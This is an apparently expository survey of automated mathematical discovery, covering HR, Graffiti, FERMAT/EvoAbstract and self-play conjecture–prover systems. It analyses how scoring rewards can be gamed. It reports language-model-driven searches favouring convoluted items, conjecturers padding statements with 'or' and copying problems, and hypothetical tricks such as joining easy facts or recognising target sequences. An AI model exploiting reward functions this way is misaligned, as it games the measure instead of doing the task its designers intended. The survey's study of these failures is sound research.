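There are eight such groups if we ignore differences in labelling, and f gives them the values 1, 4, 3, 8, 16, 5, 12 and 18. These are all different, so the function gets a perfect score, and it surprised the people who wrote HR. It stops working at eight elements, where two different groups, the symmetries of a square and the quaternion group, both get 40. The function met the criterion HR was given, but a perfect score on eight examples was weak evidence that it captured anything general about groups.

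### Refactorable numbers

HR produced the concept of refactorable numbers the first time Colton tried it on number theory. Its production rules reach the concept in a few steps. The size rule counts the divisors of each integer, and a combining rule keeps the integers whose divisor count is itself one of their divisors. For example, 12 is kept because it has six divisors and 6 divides 12, while 10 is dropped because it has four divisors and 4 does not divide 10.

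Colton saw the sequence before he knew its definition. He liked that it mixed odd and even numbers, had enough terms below 100 and showed no obvious pattern. He was surprised to find it missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. He then read HR's definition, which was very simple. Colton therefore chose HR's concept using a kind of taste that HR's measures did not include.

He then proved several facts about refactorable numbers, including that every odd one is a square. If n is odd and refactorable, its number of divisors divides n and so is also odd. Divisors come in pairs d and n/d, so their total can be odd only if some d equals n/d, which makes n a square. HR correctly conjectured that refactorable numbers always leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. Another of its conjectures, based only on the integers up to 100, implied that no refactorable square is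 also divisible by one less than its number of divisors. This holds for a very long way but fails at 36,360,900, which has 135 divisors and is divisible by both 135 and 134.

In March 1999 Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told Colton that they had already defined the refactorable numbers in 1990, under the name "tau numbers". Colton took this as further evidence that the numbers were interesting. That is reasonable, since two mathematicians had independently thought them worth a paper. Others have worked on them since. Colton had conjectured that no three consecutive integers are all refactorable, after finding no such triple below 10⁵³. MathWorld's *Refactorable Number* reports that Zelinsky proved this in 2002.

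Mathematicians have otherwise been lukewarm. One who had written a paper on the numbers described them as natural and fun to play with, but recreational, and did not expect them to lead to deep insights. Another guessed that a much cruder program would do about as well by taking ten simple properties of an integer, such as its number of divisors or the sum of its prime factors, and joining them in pairs with relations such as "equals" or "divides". Lenat and Brown raised the same doubt about AM, that the results may owe more to the generator than to the score.

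In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton sensibly argues that a new concept with no interesting provable properties and no obvious application to earlier results may be an invention, but mathematicians are unlikely to accept it as a discovery. Refactorable numbers have some provable properties, but it is harder to name a problem outside their own small subject that they help to solve.

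In a ten-minute run that Colton and colleagues report, HR produced 233 integer sequences, of which 51 were already in the encyclopedia. This overlap is good evidence that HR's production rules make the kind of sequence people study. Forty of the 51 turned up in the first minute, when the definitions were still short. Colton and his colleagues rejected 45 of the 182 new sequences because they were finite or too specialised, such as one whose terms are all zero except the fourth, which is 3. They thought the other 137 were worth investigating, though they were judging their own program's output.

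By then the encyclopedia had accepted 17 of HR's sequences. Its editor, Neil Sloane, asked that a sequence be infinite, well defined and interesting, but the standard for "interesting" was not very high. HR also invented OEIS sequence *A036433*, which lists the numbers whose count of divisors appears among their decimal digits. For example, 14 has four divisors and contains the digit 4. Hardy would have grouped this sequence with his digit-cube example, since it depends on writing numbers in base ten.

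To justify a new sequence, HR looked for relationships with sequences already in the encyclopedia, and the researchers saw this score fail in one run. HR had invented the sequence of integers with a square number of divisors, and its search for other sequences contained in it returned 3,605. One was a sequence of primes with a special property of their digits, even though every prime has exactly two divisors and 2 is not a square. The match counted because the stored terms of the two sequences covered different ranges, so no comparison could produce a counterexample. Requiring at least three shared terms cut the list to 390.

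### Graffiti's inequalities

A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Mathematicians describe graphs with numbers called invariants. For example, the chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that no two joined nodes have the same colour, and the maximum degree is the largest number of edges meeting at any node. Some invariants take a very long time to compute, so it is useful to bound them using invariants that are easier to compute.

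Fajtlowicz gave Graffiti a list of invariants and a database of graphs. The program added invariants together and proposed that one sum is never larger than another. Its 18th recorded conjecture was that, for every graph,

chromatic number + radius ≤ maximum degree + number of nodes with that degree.

Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it held for all the stored graphs. Far too many passed this test, including trivial ones such as "the radius is at most the radius plus 1", where the radius is the distance from a graph's most central node to the node farthest from it. A rule called the beagle heuristic removed many of the trivial ones by rejecting inequalities whose two sides were too close in meaning.

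The Dalmatian heuristic removed conjectures that added no information. Suppose that Graffiti has already proposed the upper bounds r₁, r₂, …, rₖ for an invariant p, and now considers the bound p(G) ≤ q(G). It accepts the new bound only if some stored graph G₀ satisfies

q(G₀) < rᵢ(G₀) for every i from 1 to k.

The new bound must give a smaller number than every earlier bound on at least one graph. In one respect, this measures novelty better than HR does, because rewording a conjecture does not help it pass.

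By 2000, Colton and colleagues had counted more than 60 papers about Graffiti's conjectures, which had attracted some of the best-known graph theorists. They attribute part of this success to the difficulty and importance of the kind of inequality Graffiti produced. Fajtlowicz's taste also deserves credit, because he chose the invariants, recorded only conjectures he could not easily prove, and sent promising ones to people who might be interested. The 60 papers therefore don't show how well the Dalmatian heuristic would have done without him.

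### A bound that fits one graph

The heuristic also accepts worthless bounds. Consider a star with ten points, that is, one central node joined to ten others. It needs two colours, and its maximum degree is 10. A standard theorem says that the chromatic number is at most the maximum degree plus 1, which gives a bound of 11 for the star. Now take the following bound:

q(G) = 2 if G is this star, and the maximum degree plus 1,000 otherwise.

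The conjecture is true for every graph. It beats the standard bound on the star, giving 2 instead of 11, so it passes the Dalmatian test if the star is in the database. But it only records one chromatic number the program had already computed.

If a program adds a bound like this for every stored graph, then the best bound on each graph equals the true value. No correct bound can be lower, so the Dalmatian test will reject every later conjecture, however good, until someone adds a graph. When the invariant and its bounds are whole numbers, each accepted conjecture reduces the total gap between the best existing bounds and the true values, summed over all stored graphs, by at least 1. A total gap of 200 therefore allows at most 200 more conjectures, and worthless ones can use up all of it.

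Graffiti could not produce the star bound, because it only added up invariants that Fajtlowicz had supplied. The example therefore shows a weakness in the filter, which matters more for programs that can express more kinds of bounds. A natural repair is to prefer inequalities that are exact for many graphs. Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, a successor to Graffiti, keeps the Dalmatian test but ranks conjectures by their "touch number", the number of stored graphs for which the two sides are equal. The star bound would have a touch number of 1 and rank near the bottom. But the touch number depends on the database, and fifty stars in it would make a fact about stars look widely applicable.

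Stored examples also let false conjectures through. Johansson and Smallbone (2021), in *Automated Conjecturing in QuickSpec*, say that Graffiti's fixed set of graphs led it to produce relatively many non-theorems. Their program, QuickSpec, looks for equations between functions and generates new random test values whenever it needs them. Its simple test of interest is to ignore any expression it can already simplify using the equations found so far.

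Johansson and Smallbone tried QuickSpec on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which the order and grouping of a multiplication both matter. It found 14 equations, 12 of which already had standard names. They assume that mathematicians name the properties they find interesting, so the share of named equations is a quick test of agreement with experts. The test is small, and it covers a subject that people had already explored. On another algebra, they thought 5 of the 8 equations were interesting. The other three followed from the distributive law, and QuickSpec had kept two of them only because it found them before it found the law. The Dalmatian test also depends on order, since a weak bound passes if it is found before a stronger one. Fajtlowicz dealt with this by removing the weaker conjectures by hand.

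### Agreement to many digits

The Ramanujan Machine, a project from the Technion in Israel, searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. Many of them are continued fractions, which have the form

b₀ + a₁/(b₁ + a₂/(b₂ + a₃/(b₃ + …))).

The program computes candidate formulas numerically and keeps those that agree with a constant to many digits. This filters out false formulas very well. If we compare a million continued fractions with a million simple expressions in π, with all the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, we should expect about a hundred of the 10¹² pairs to agree to ten decimal places by accident. At fifty places, the expected number falls to about 10⁻³⁸.

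More digits do not show that a formula is new or worth having. Multiplying a₁, b₁ and a₂ by the same non-zero number leaves the value of the continued fraction unchanged, so one known formula yields unlimited different-looking ones, all correct to every digit. Critics of the project objected that some of its published formulas were already known or easy to derive from known results. A program can detect rescaled copies by putting every fraction into a standard form before comparing it with the literature. Less obvious derivations are harder to catch and usually require a mathematician who knows the classical identities.

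## A score learned from textbook mathematics in FERMAT

HR's users had to choose the weights in its score themselves. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead used a search method called EvoAbstract to find a score. A language model writes many small scoring programs, and each program guides an exploration of elementary mathematics in an environment called FERMAT. The search keeps the programs whose explorations recover the most items from a fixed list of known results. The team presented FERMAT and EvoAbstract in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

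### A theory as a growing graph

FERMAT stores a theory as a graph whose nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems, with arrows from each item to the items made from it. Each definition has a formal statement, a short Python program that tests whether given numbers satisfy it, and stored examples and non-examples. Each action either adds an item to the graph or tries to settle a conjecture. Following HR, FERMAT adds items using production rules, nine for definitions and four for conjectures. The automatic prover Z3 has two seconds to prove or refute each conjecture.

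The smallest starting theory contains only zero, equality and the successor function, which adds 1. One route from there to the primes is:

- Repeating the successor function n times gives addition.
- Repeating addition, starting from zero, gives multiplication.
- Asking whether some z satisfies x × z = y gives "x divides y".
- Keeping the numbers with exactly two divisors gives the primes, as in HR.

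The route is short, but the same rules also produce a huge number of useless items. FERMAT blocks only a few of these outright, such as conjectures of the form "P implies P".

The reward for an action *a* that turns the theory S into S′ is

R(S, a, S′) = 1 if the new item is on the list, and 0 otherwise.

The number theory list has 180 items. Tsoukalas and colleagues took most of them from a book of training problems for the US olympiad team and added a few famous conjectures, including Goldbach's. A second list has 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, a system of 27 "numbers" that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided.

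### Programs that rate each step

This reward gives an agent very little guidance, because most actions earn nothing. The scoring programs provide more guidance by rating every item in the context of the current theory. They can use features such as how many steps an item took to build, how many later items use it, how many examples it has and whether Z3 has proved it.

At each step, the program rates all the definitions in the theory, and FERMAT draws a few at random, favouring those with high ratings. It finds the actions that apply to them and tries out a random subset. The program then rates the item that each of these actions would produce, and FERMAT draws one action, again favouring high ratings. The list is used only at the end, when the number of listed items found becomes the program's fitness.

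EvoAbstract evolves the programs in four separate populations. In each of 64 rounds, it gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, some of the better programs from one population and prompts it to write an improved version. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful pieces of code from successful programs, which later programs can reuse. Without this step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran for comparison. Each result with either method took about 18 hours on 64 processors in parallel.

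### What the searches found

Tsoukalas and colleagues evaluated scores by running 64 episodes of 60 seconds each and averaging the number of listed items found. They used three starting theories: the small one above, an arithmetic theory that already included addition, multiplication and divisibility, and the finite field. Figures in brackets are standard deviations over four runs of the whole search.

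| Scoring method | Zero and successor | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five HR measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average program | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best program | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 (2.97) | 23.98 (10.50) | 9.82 (4.83) |
| FunSearch | 10.23 (1.70) | 22.41 (2.68) | 11.34 (4.09) |

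Evolution clearly helped from the arithmetic start, where it found more than twice as many items as any other method. The search favours programs that were lucky in their 16 trial episodes, but that luck probably adds only a point or two. The gain also cannot come from a stronger language model, because the evolved programs were written by GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller than GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote 64 programs without the repeated feedback from the list that evolution used, and the best of them found 9.45 items.

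The evidence for EvoAbstract's extra step is much weaker. From the arithmetic start, its average was 1.57 items higher than FunSearch's, but with four runs and a standard deviation of 10.50, that average is uncertain by about 5 items. FunSearch did better from the other two starts, though those gaps are also within the noise. Tsoukalas and colleagues observed that EvoAbstract often improved faster at first and then got stuck, because the reusable pieces made it hard for the model to write anything different.

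Even 24 items is only 13 per cent of the list. The evolved programs led FERMAT from zero and successor to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. The primes were then only a step or two away, but FERMAT reached them only from the arithmetic start. By that time the graph was so large that the useful actions involving primes were hard to pick out. If FERMAT tries 100 of 10,000 possible actions, for example, any particular action has a 1 per cent chance of being considered at that step, however highly the program would have rated its result. FERMAT also found few of the listed conjectures, probably because there are fewer correct ways to state a conjecture than to define a concept.

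### How the programs went wrong

GPT-4o's programs tended to reward items that took many steps to build and had many connections. With one published example, FERMAT produced increasingly convoluted objects, because they scored well, and found few of the listed items. This is an observed case of gaming, since the search could raise the program's score without producing better mathematics. HR's comprehensibility measure, which prefers short constructions, did better than the average GPT-4o program from every starting point.

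The evolved programs are better, but they are still weighted sums of features much like HR's. The best EvoAbstract program from the zero-and-successor start gives its largest weight to the number of items an item was built from or helped to build. It also rewards features such as depth, connections, having been proved and variety in the rules used. None of these features depends on a theorem's content.

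Some of the components do not measure what their names suggest. The "uniqueness" score counts the examples that are not also non-examples and divides by one more than the number of examples. No input is both, so with n examples the score is always n/(n + 1), which depends only on the number of examples. The "example balance" score divides the number of examples by one more than the number of non-examples, so a condition with 50 examples and no non-examples scores 50. With this component's weight of 0.05, that adds 2.5 to a plain weighted sum, whereas being proved adds only 0.1. "Equal to itself", which ranked first on HR's applicability measure, would also score very well on this one. This weakness is in the code, and the published results do not show a search exploiting it.

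Tsoukalas and colleagues do report a related failure. Their best programs rated "equals" far too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. FunSearch's best program from the same start shows how this can happen. Its most heavily weighted component is

0.3 × (connections + log(1 + stored instances)) / (1 + √depth + inputs),

where "inputs" is the number of items used directly to build the item being rated. Equality is there from the start, so its depth and inputs are both 0, and each new item built from it adds 0.3 to its rating. For a definition four steps deep and built from two inputs, each new use adds only 0.06. FERMAT uses highly rated definitions more often, which raises their ratings further, so equality can run away from everything else.

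Little in the search selected against this fault. "Equals" is useful early on, and the outer reward penalises vacuous statements only through the time they waste. A program can therefore produce 24 listed items along with any number of worthless ones and still beat a program that produces only 20 listed items. EvoAbstract selects programs for how well they guide a 60-second search, so a high rating may mean only that an item is useful for building others.

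### Paying only for known mathematics

A more basic problem is that the outer reward rewards only rediscovery. If FERMAT invented a concept that changed number theory, the concept would score 0 unless it was already on the list, just like "not equal to 7". The refactorable numbers would also score 0 unless someone had listed them. A search that uses its minute on an unlisted but promising idea scores worse than one that finds a few more textbook facts, so evolution selects against such exploration.

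All listed items earn the same reward, so the primes are worth no more than the fact that every number divides itself. An agent with only a minute to search does better by collecting shallow items. Some ideas are also on the list more than once. A number is even if 2 divides it, or if it is double another number, and these are separate constructions in FERMAT. Tsoukalas and colleagues included such duplicates so that an agent would earn the reward whichever route it took. But under the current formula, an agent that defines evenness both ways can collect two points for one idea.

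A scoring program could also game the list more directly, because it can read an item's stored examples. It could check whether they begin 2, 3, 5, 7 and, if so, give the item a perfect rating. GPT-4o-mini can certainly identify sequences that appear in textbooks. Such a program would find more listed items without containing any general measure of interest. The published programs only count and compare examples, so this danger remains hypothetical. A good test would be to remove everything about primes from the list, evolve a program on the rest, and see whether it still leads FERMAT to the primes and the theorems about them.

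There is still a reasonable case for rediscovery. It lets Tsoukalas and colleagues quickly compare two scoring programs without asking mathematicians to read thousands of definitions. The programs can also rate items that are not on the list, so one that had learned something general could be used beyond the textbook. Tsoukalas and colleagues call their work a starting point and hope that extensions of FERMAT could lead to new mathematics. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) support the general idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Under their criteria for automated discovery, an agent need only go beyond its starting knowledge, provided that its design would in principle let it go beyond human knowledge too.

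They also set two requirements that FERMAT's reward leaves out. The agent should select a few of its proposals as discoveries, with an independent criterion to confirm the choice. It should also keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. As far as they know, no system has yet done this, and they add that nobody knows what objective such a system should optimise.

### Follow-ups in 2026

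Rediscovery can also look more impressive than it is if the starting material already contains much of the answer. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) reports a system that was given data on a large collection of polyhedra and rediscovered homology, a way of using linear algebra to detect holes in shapes. The researchers found that even simple feedback about proofs could transform the results. But they acknowledge that the original breakthrough was realising that linear algebra could capture an object's shape at all, and that this was hard to control for in their experiments. FERMAT has a milder version of the problem. Every item on its lists can be reached from the starting concepts using the supplied rules, so the agent never has to invent a new kind of construction. In *Automated Theory Formation and Interestingness in Mathematics*, a 2026 talk at Harvard,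 Tsoukalas still presented developing new theories automatically as a broader challenge than helping with selected research problems.

*Towards Learning a Metric for Mathematical Interestingness* (Verma, 2026) describes ongoing work that scores conjectures without a list of target items, so an unlisted idea can earn a reward. The method uses ProofWiki, an online collection of definitions and proofs. A conjecture scores higher if it links distant or thinly connected parts of the collection, and a separate measure checks that it is not trivial. But, as Poincaré's warning about distant combinations suggests, a system could raise this score by joining unrelated concepts. Whether the triviality check would stop this depends on how well it recognises such conjectures.

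*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) provides some evidence against relying on distance. Gangloff studied which theorems the contributors to Lean's library mathlib mark as main results, and learned weights for features of each theorem's statement and proof. His measure of the distance between the subfields a theorem connects added no information beyond the number of subfields. The full set of features did much better, ranking a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same subfield in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

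People selected the textbook problems that FERMAT's score is learned from, and Tsoukalas and colleagues selected the list, so Gangloff's description of the score as learned independently of what humans select is misleading. The two methods differ instead in what they learn from. FERMAT's list contains only the items that count, with no examples of mathematics that people considered and passed over, whereas mathlib contains thousands of theorems that its contributors did not mark.

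His results for definitions are less encouraging for FERMAT, which spends most of its effort choosing definitions. Features available when a definition is written ranked the main definitions above others in only 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 68 per cent for measures of later use. The figure for weights learned from theorems was just 52 per cent. FERMAT's programs count uses, but a newly proposed definition has none. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. This would be difficult in a 60-second episode.

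## Rewarding conjectures that are hard but provable

FERMAT's outer reward could only count items on a list of known results, but self-play doesn't need a list. It jointly trains a conjecturer that writes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer's reward for a statement depends on the prover's pass rate, the share of its proof attempts that succeed. The reward is highest when the pass rate is low but above zero.

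### How the reward sets the difficulty

The prover still earns 1 for each accepted proof. Suppose that it makes k attempts at a conjecture c, and m of them succeed. A common reward for the conjecturer is

r(c) = 1 − m/k if m is at least 1, and 0 if m = 0.

If the prover attempts each statement eight times, a statement it proves once earns 0.875, and one it proves seven times earns 0.125. A statement it proves every time earns nothing, and so does one it never proves, which may be false.

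This produces a curriculum that adjusts to the prover's ability. As the prover learns from its successful proofs, its pass rate on familiar kinds of statement rises and the reward for them falls, so the conjecturer has to write harder statements. If they are too hard, every proof attempt fails and the conjecturer gets no reward. Statements of intermediate difficulty also help the prover learn, because it has little left to learn from statements it always proves and gets no correct proofs to learn from if it always fails.

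### Minimo and the bare axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an early system of this kind. Minimo began with an untrained language model and the axioms of either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. An untrained model would mostly write gibberish, so Minimo restricted it to symbols that could continue a well-formed statement.

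In each of Minimo's five rounds, a model wrote 200 conjectures, searched for proofs and trained on the results. Minimo measured difficulty by the probability the model assigned to the steps of a proof, with lower probabilities meaning harder proofs. This is a finer measure than the pass rate. Minimo labelled the 10 per cent of statements with the least probable proofs "hard" and the 50 per cent with the most probable proofs "trivial". The model learned to write statements that matched a given label, so Minimo could prompt it for hard ones.

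At first the search proved only 10 to 20 per cent of the conjectures. Minimo also learned from the failed searches by relabelling them. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo then trained on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without relabelling, the conjecturer reverted to easy statements in all three subjects.

With it, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. The prover also improved on 35 laws of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean. These tests were small, but they suggest that practice on invented statements carried over to theorems chosen by people.

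The invented statements themselves were less impressive. In group theory, where e is the identity element, early conjectures included e = e. By the last round, the one with the longest proof was that for every g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

The premise makes both sides products of e with itself, so the statement is almost as trivial as e = e, but its proof took nine steps. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that Minimo mostly found harder conjectures by making statements longer and more complicated. They attribute this to its fixed library. Minimo could not add lemmas or definitions, so it could not state a deep result briefly.

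### STP and its filters

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, started from a language model that could already write Lean proofs, and used it as both conjecturer and prover. To teach it to conjecture, they took pairs of theorems from the same library file whose proofs used the same lemma, and trained the model to write the later theorem when given the earlier one and the lemma. They then ran self-play alongside LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 problems that had been machine-translated into Lean and came without proofs. Each round had four steps:

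1. The conjecturer received a problem that the prover had already solved, its proof and usually a lemma from that proof, and wrote a related conjecture.
2. The prover made 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and each unsolved problem.
3. Lean checked the attempts, and the prover trained on the correct ones.
4. The conjecturer trained on conjectures that the prover had proved between one and eight times out of 32, as long as the proof used the given lemma.

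In early runs, most conjectures ended up being about algebraic manipulation, even when the starting problem came from number theory. Dong and Ma responded by limiting how often any one lemma could appear in the prompts. They also gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unsolved problems, as measured by the model's internal representations. To remove inelegant conjectures, they computed

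E(c) = length of the shortest correct proof of c / length of c

and discarded the lowest-scoring fifth. This removes long statements with short proofs.

After 48 rounds and 3.6 million conjectures, the system had proved 28.5 per cent of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was about 13 per cent, from expert iteration, which trains a prover on its own correct proofs without inventing any statements. On miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school-level problems, the final model solved 65.0 per cent with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9 per cent for a version of the same base model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A run that left out the practice problems from miniF2F and a second benchmark, ProofNet, reached 61.1 per cent. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, the final model solved 8 out of 644, and the previous best was 6. Later provers have scored much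 higher on these benchmarks.

To isolate what the conjectures contributed, Dong and Ma retrained the final model with and without the proofs of its conjectures. With 128 attempts per problem, including these proofs raised the miniF2F score from 58.3 to 61.2 per cent and the score on ProofNet, which has college-level problems, from 17.4 to 19.5 per cent. The conjectures probably helped by supplying more correct proofs to train on. At one point in a run with the proof assistant Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unsolved problems had succeeded, whereas the prover proved at least 47 per cent of the conjectures.

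### Ten easy facts

Suppose a statement joins ten unrelated facts with "and", and the prover has a pass rate of 0.8 on each fact. If its successes on them are independent, it proves the whole statement with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Measured by pass rate, the statement looks as hard as a deep theorem that the prover proves equally often. With 32 attempts, it would land in STP's range of one to eight successes about 97 per cent of the time.

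For the common reward, we can work out how many facts it is best to join. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)ᵏ,

where the second term removes the cases in which all k attempts fail. With eight attempts, this is highest when q is about 0.26, which is almost exactly the pass rate of six facts joined together.

| Facts joined | Pass rate | Expected reward with 8 attempts |
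|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A conjecturer can therefore more than triple its reward by joining six easy facts, without having a new idea. If the prover improves and its pass rate on each fact rises to 0.95, the conjecturer does best by joining about 26 facts. The reward still produces a curriculum, but the prover learns only to get through longer lists.

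Real successes are not independent. If the prover tends to succeed or fail on all ten facts together, the pass rate stays nearer 0.8 and the trick gains little. The trick is also easy to counter by splitting a statement at each "and" and testing the parts separately. With eight attempts at each of the ten facts, the prover would miss at least one of them in only about one case in 40,000.

STP's elegancy filter would not catch the trick, because joining ten similar facts makes both the statement and the proof about ten times longer, so their ratio hardly changes. The conjunction can also meet the lemma requirement, since only one of the ten facts has to use the lemma. Dong and Ma did not report that conjunctions came to dominate, but one of their sample outputs joins two inequalities. It states that, for positive a, b and c that add up to 1, two expressions are each at least 3/4. The first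 expression is always at least 9, and the second is always exactly 3.

Arbitrary constants can also make a statement hard without making it interesting. Consider the claim that there are integers a and b with

48,271a − 30,103b = 1.

It is true because the two constants have no common factor, and Euclid's algorithm finds a and b. By hand this takes 14 divisions and about as many substitutions. A prover that gets each of 28 steps right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in about 24 per cent of its attempts, which earns close to the highest expected reward. Nearly 5 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers have no common factor, and each gives another statement of the same kind. The elegancy filter would favour these statements because they are short and have long proofs. The reward would fall only once the prover learned to cite the general theorem that covers them all. This example is also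 hypothetical.

### Conjecturers that drifted

A longer run produced contrived statements of a slightly different kind. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran self-play on 3,323 Lean problems for about 200 rounds. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer wrote a simpler related statement. Its reward was 1 minus the statement's pass rate, or zero if the statement was never proved or was among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch.

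Under this reward alone, the conjecturer learned to write long conclusions full of alternatives joined by "or". Such conclusions appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems but more than 80 per cent of the generated ones, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. The conjecturer was gaming the reward in an actual run, since complicated statements scored higher but helped the prover no more than simpler ones did.

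Padding a statement with "or" may be even easier than padding it with "and". A true statement stays true whatever is added with "or", but the prover has more text to read and more wrong alternatives to try. Adding an unproved claim with "and" can make a true statement false, and then it earns no reward. Splitting the statement and testing each part would not help with "or", because most of the parts may be false.

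Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a copy of the starting model that grades each conjecture, and multiplied its score by the difficulty reward. The guide rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy of the premises as 0 or 1. Its score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

but never below 0, and it is exactly 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. With the guide, the length of conclusions and the share with "or" stayed close to those of the original problems.

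The effect on the prover was smaller. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the problems with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. They warn against reading much into differences below 1.1 points, so this gap of 1.6 points is suggestive at best, although the guided version was ahead throughout training. Both versions did much better than reinforcement learning on the original problems alone, so a conjecturer can help to train a prover even if it writes many ugly statements.

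Relevance to the unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. In another version, the conjecturer was given no target problem and no guide. It wrote many statements that were hard but provable, but training on them improved the prover no more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. This is the clearest evidence in the study against rewarding difficulty alone, because the statements added nothing even as training material.

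The researchers based the guide's rubric on flaws they found in problems generated during a long test run, and told the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. If the statement about 48,271 and 30,103 had nothing to do with the target, it would probably get 1 for relevance, but it would still score 4 out of 8 because its conclusion is simple and it has no redundant premises. A very useful lemma with a moderately complex conclusion and a redundant premise would score only 5. Bailey and colleagues kept the guide fixed during training, and they expect that harder problems will need a guide that learns which statements help.

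### Rewarding usefulness and variety

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of what the prover would learn. Training on a proof changes the model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient. If two problems have similar gradients, practising one should help with the other. CompassPlay therefore rewards a conjecture when its gradient points the same way as that of a reference problem. Difficulty only determines which conjectures are eligible, as their pass rate must be strictly between 0 and 1.

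In the Lean experiments, the reference was the solved problem shown to the conjecturer as a starting point. The easiest way to match its gradient is to copy it. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of their starting problems, and many differed only in names. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1 per cent by round 40. The fix was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much wording the conjecture and its starting problem share.

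This suppressed the copying, and the prover needed 40 per cent less computing time to solve as many problems as the difficulty version had solved in 150 rounds. Each method was run only once, so the size of the saving is uncertain. A conjecturer might still reduce J by rewording a problem without changing its mathematics.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study what self-play can guarantee in principle. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover of a given type has nearly the same pass rate on both. If the network is well connected and some assumptions about training hold, a conjecturer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems is enough to make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

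The number of provable theorems can be enormous even for a very limited prover, because a list of 100 easy facts yields about 17 trillion ten-part conjunctions. Chen and Li recognise that a large collection may consist of closely related theorems, such as increasingly complex arithmetic problems. They propose counting all the theorems within a few steps of what the prover can already do. If two provers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two clusters gets the higher count. Their improved conjecturer selects nearby theorems that are spread out in this way. This should discourage endless variations on one theme, but a varied set of theorems can still be dull.

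### Better provers and better mathematics

Self-play has two possible aims, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The evidence that it helps train provers is good. In STP's comparison, training with conjectures worked better than training without them, and Bailey and colleagues report large gains over reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. In their most striking result, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the problems than a related one with 671 billion, but the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had trained on those problems for 200 rounds with eight attempts per round.

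There is much less evidence that these systems find mathematics people want. Dong and Ma give three hand-picked conjectures from the last round of STP. One sensibly generalises a sum that had a specific number in it. Another is a poor theorem, because it says that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, and the starting problem had already shown that the remainder is 0. Dong and Ma call this conjecture somewhat unusual and doubt that it would appear in any dataset, but suggest that it may still help the model to connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

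The most favourable result comes from a related system that makes and proves conjectures in Lean but learns from earlier proofs in its prompt. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that the system rediscovered a research-level theorem. The paper also describes its highlighted statements as "relatively natural to conjecture", so this result is little evidence of whether such a system could find a surprising question.

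Difficulty for one prover is a poor sign of importance, partly because it depends so much on the prover. Dong and Ma switched off several powerful proof-search tools in their Isabelle experiments to save computing time. With those tools, many of the conjectures would have been easier to prove and earned less reward, although the mathematics would have been the same. Bailey and colleagues found that one way of training the prover made its answers nearly identical from one attempt to the next. Most pass rates then went to 0 or 1, which left the conjecturer almost no reward to learn from.

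The reward also misses important statements that are very hard or very easy. Like HR's difficulty score, it gives nothing to conjectures that the prover cannot settle, which include the major open problems. It would also give nothing to the lemma that the square of a real number is never negative, because any competent prover can prove it every time. Yet it appeared in so many of STP's proofs that it was one of the lemmas that led Dong and Ma to introduce their limit.

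## Rewarding definitions that shorten the rest of mathematics

A score based on compression would reward a definition or theorem for letting people state or prove many other things more briefly. The lemma about squares would therefore score highly, as it does not under the self-play reward. HR's parsimony measure, by contrast, depended only on a concept's own examples.

### Counting the symbols

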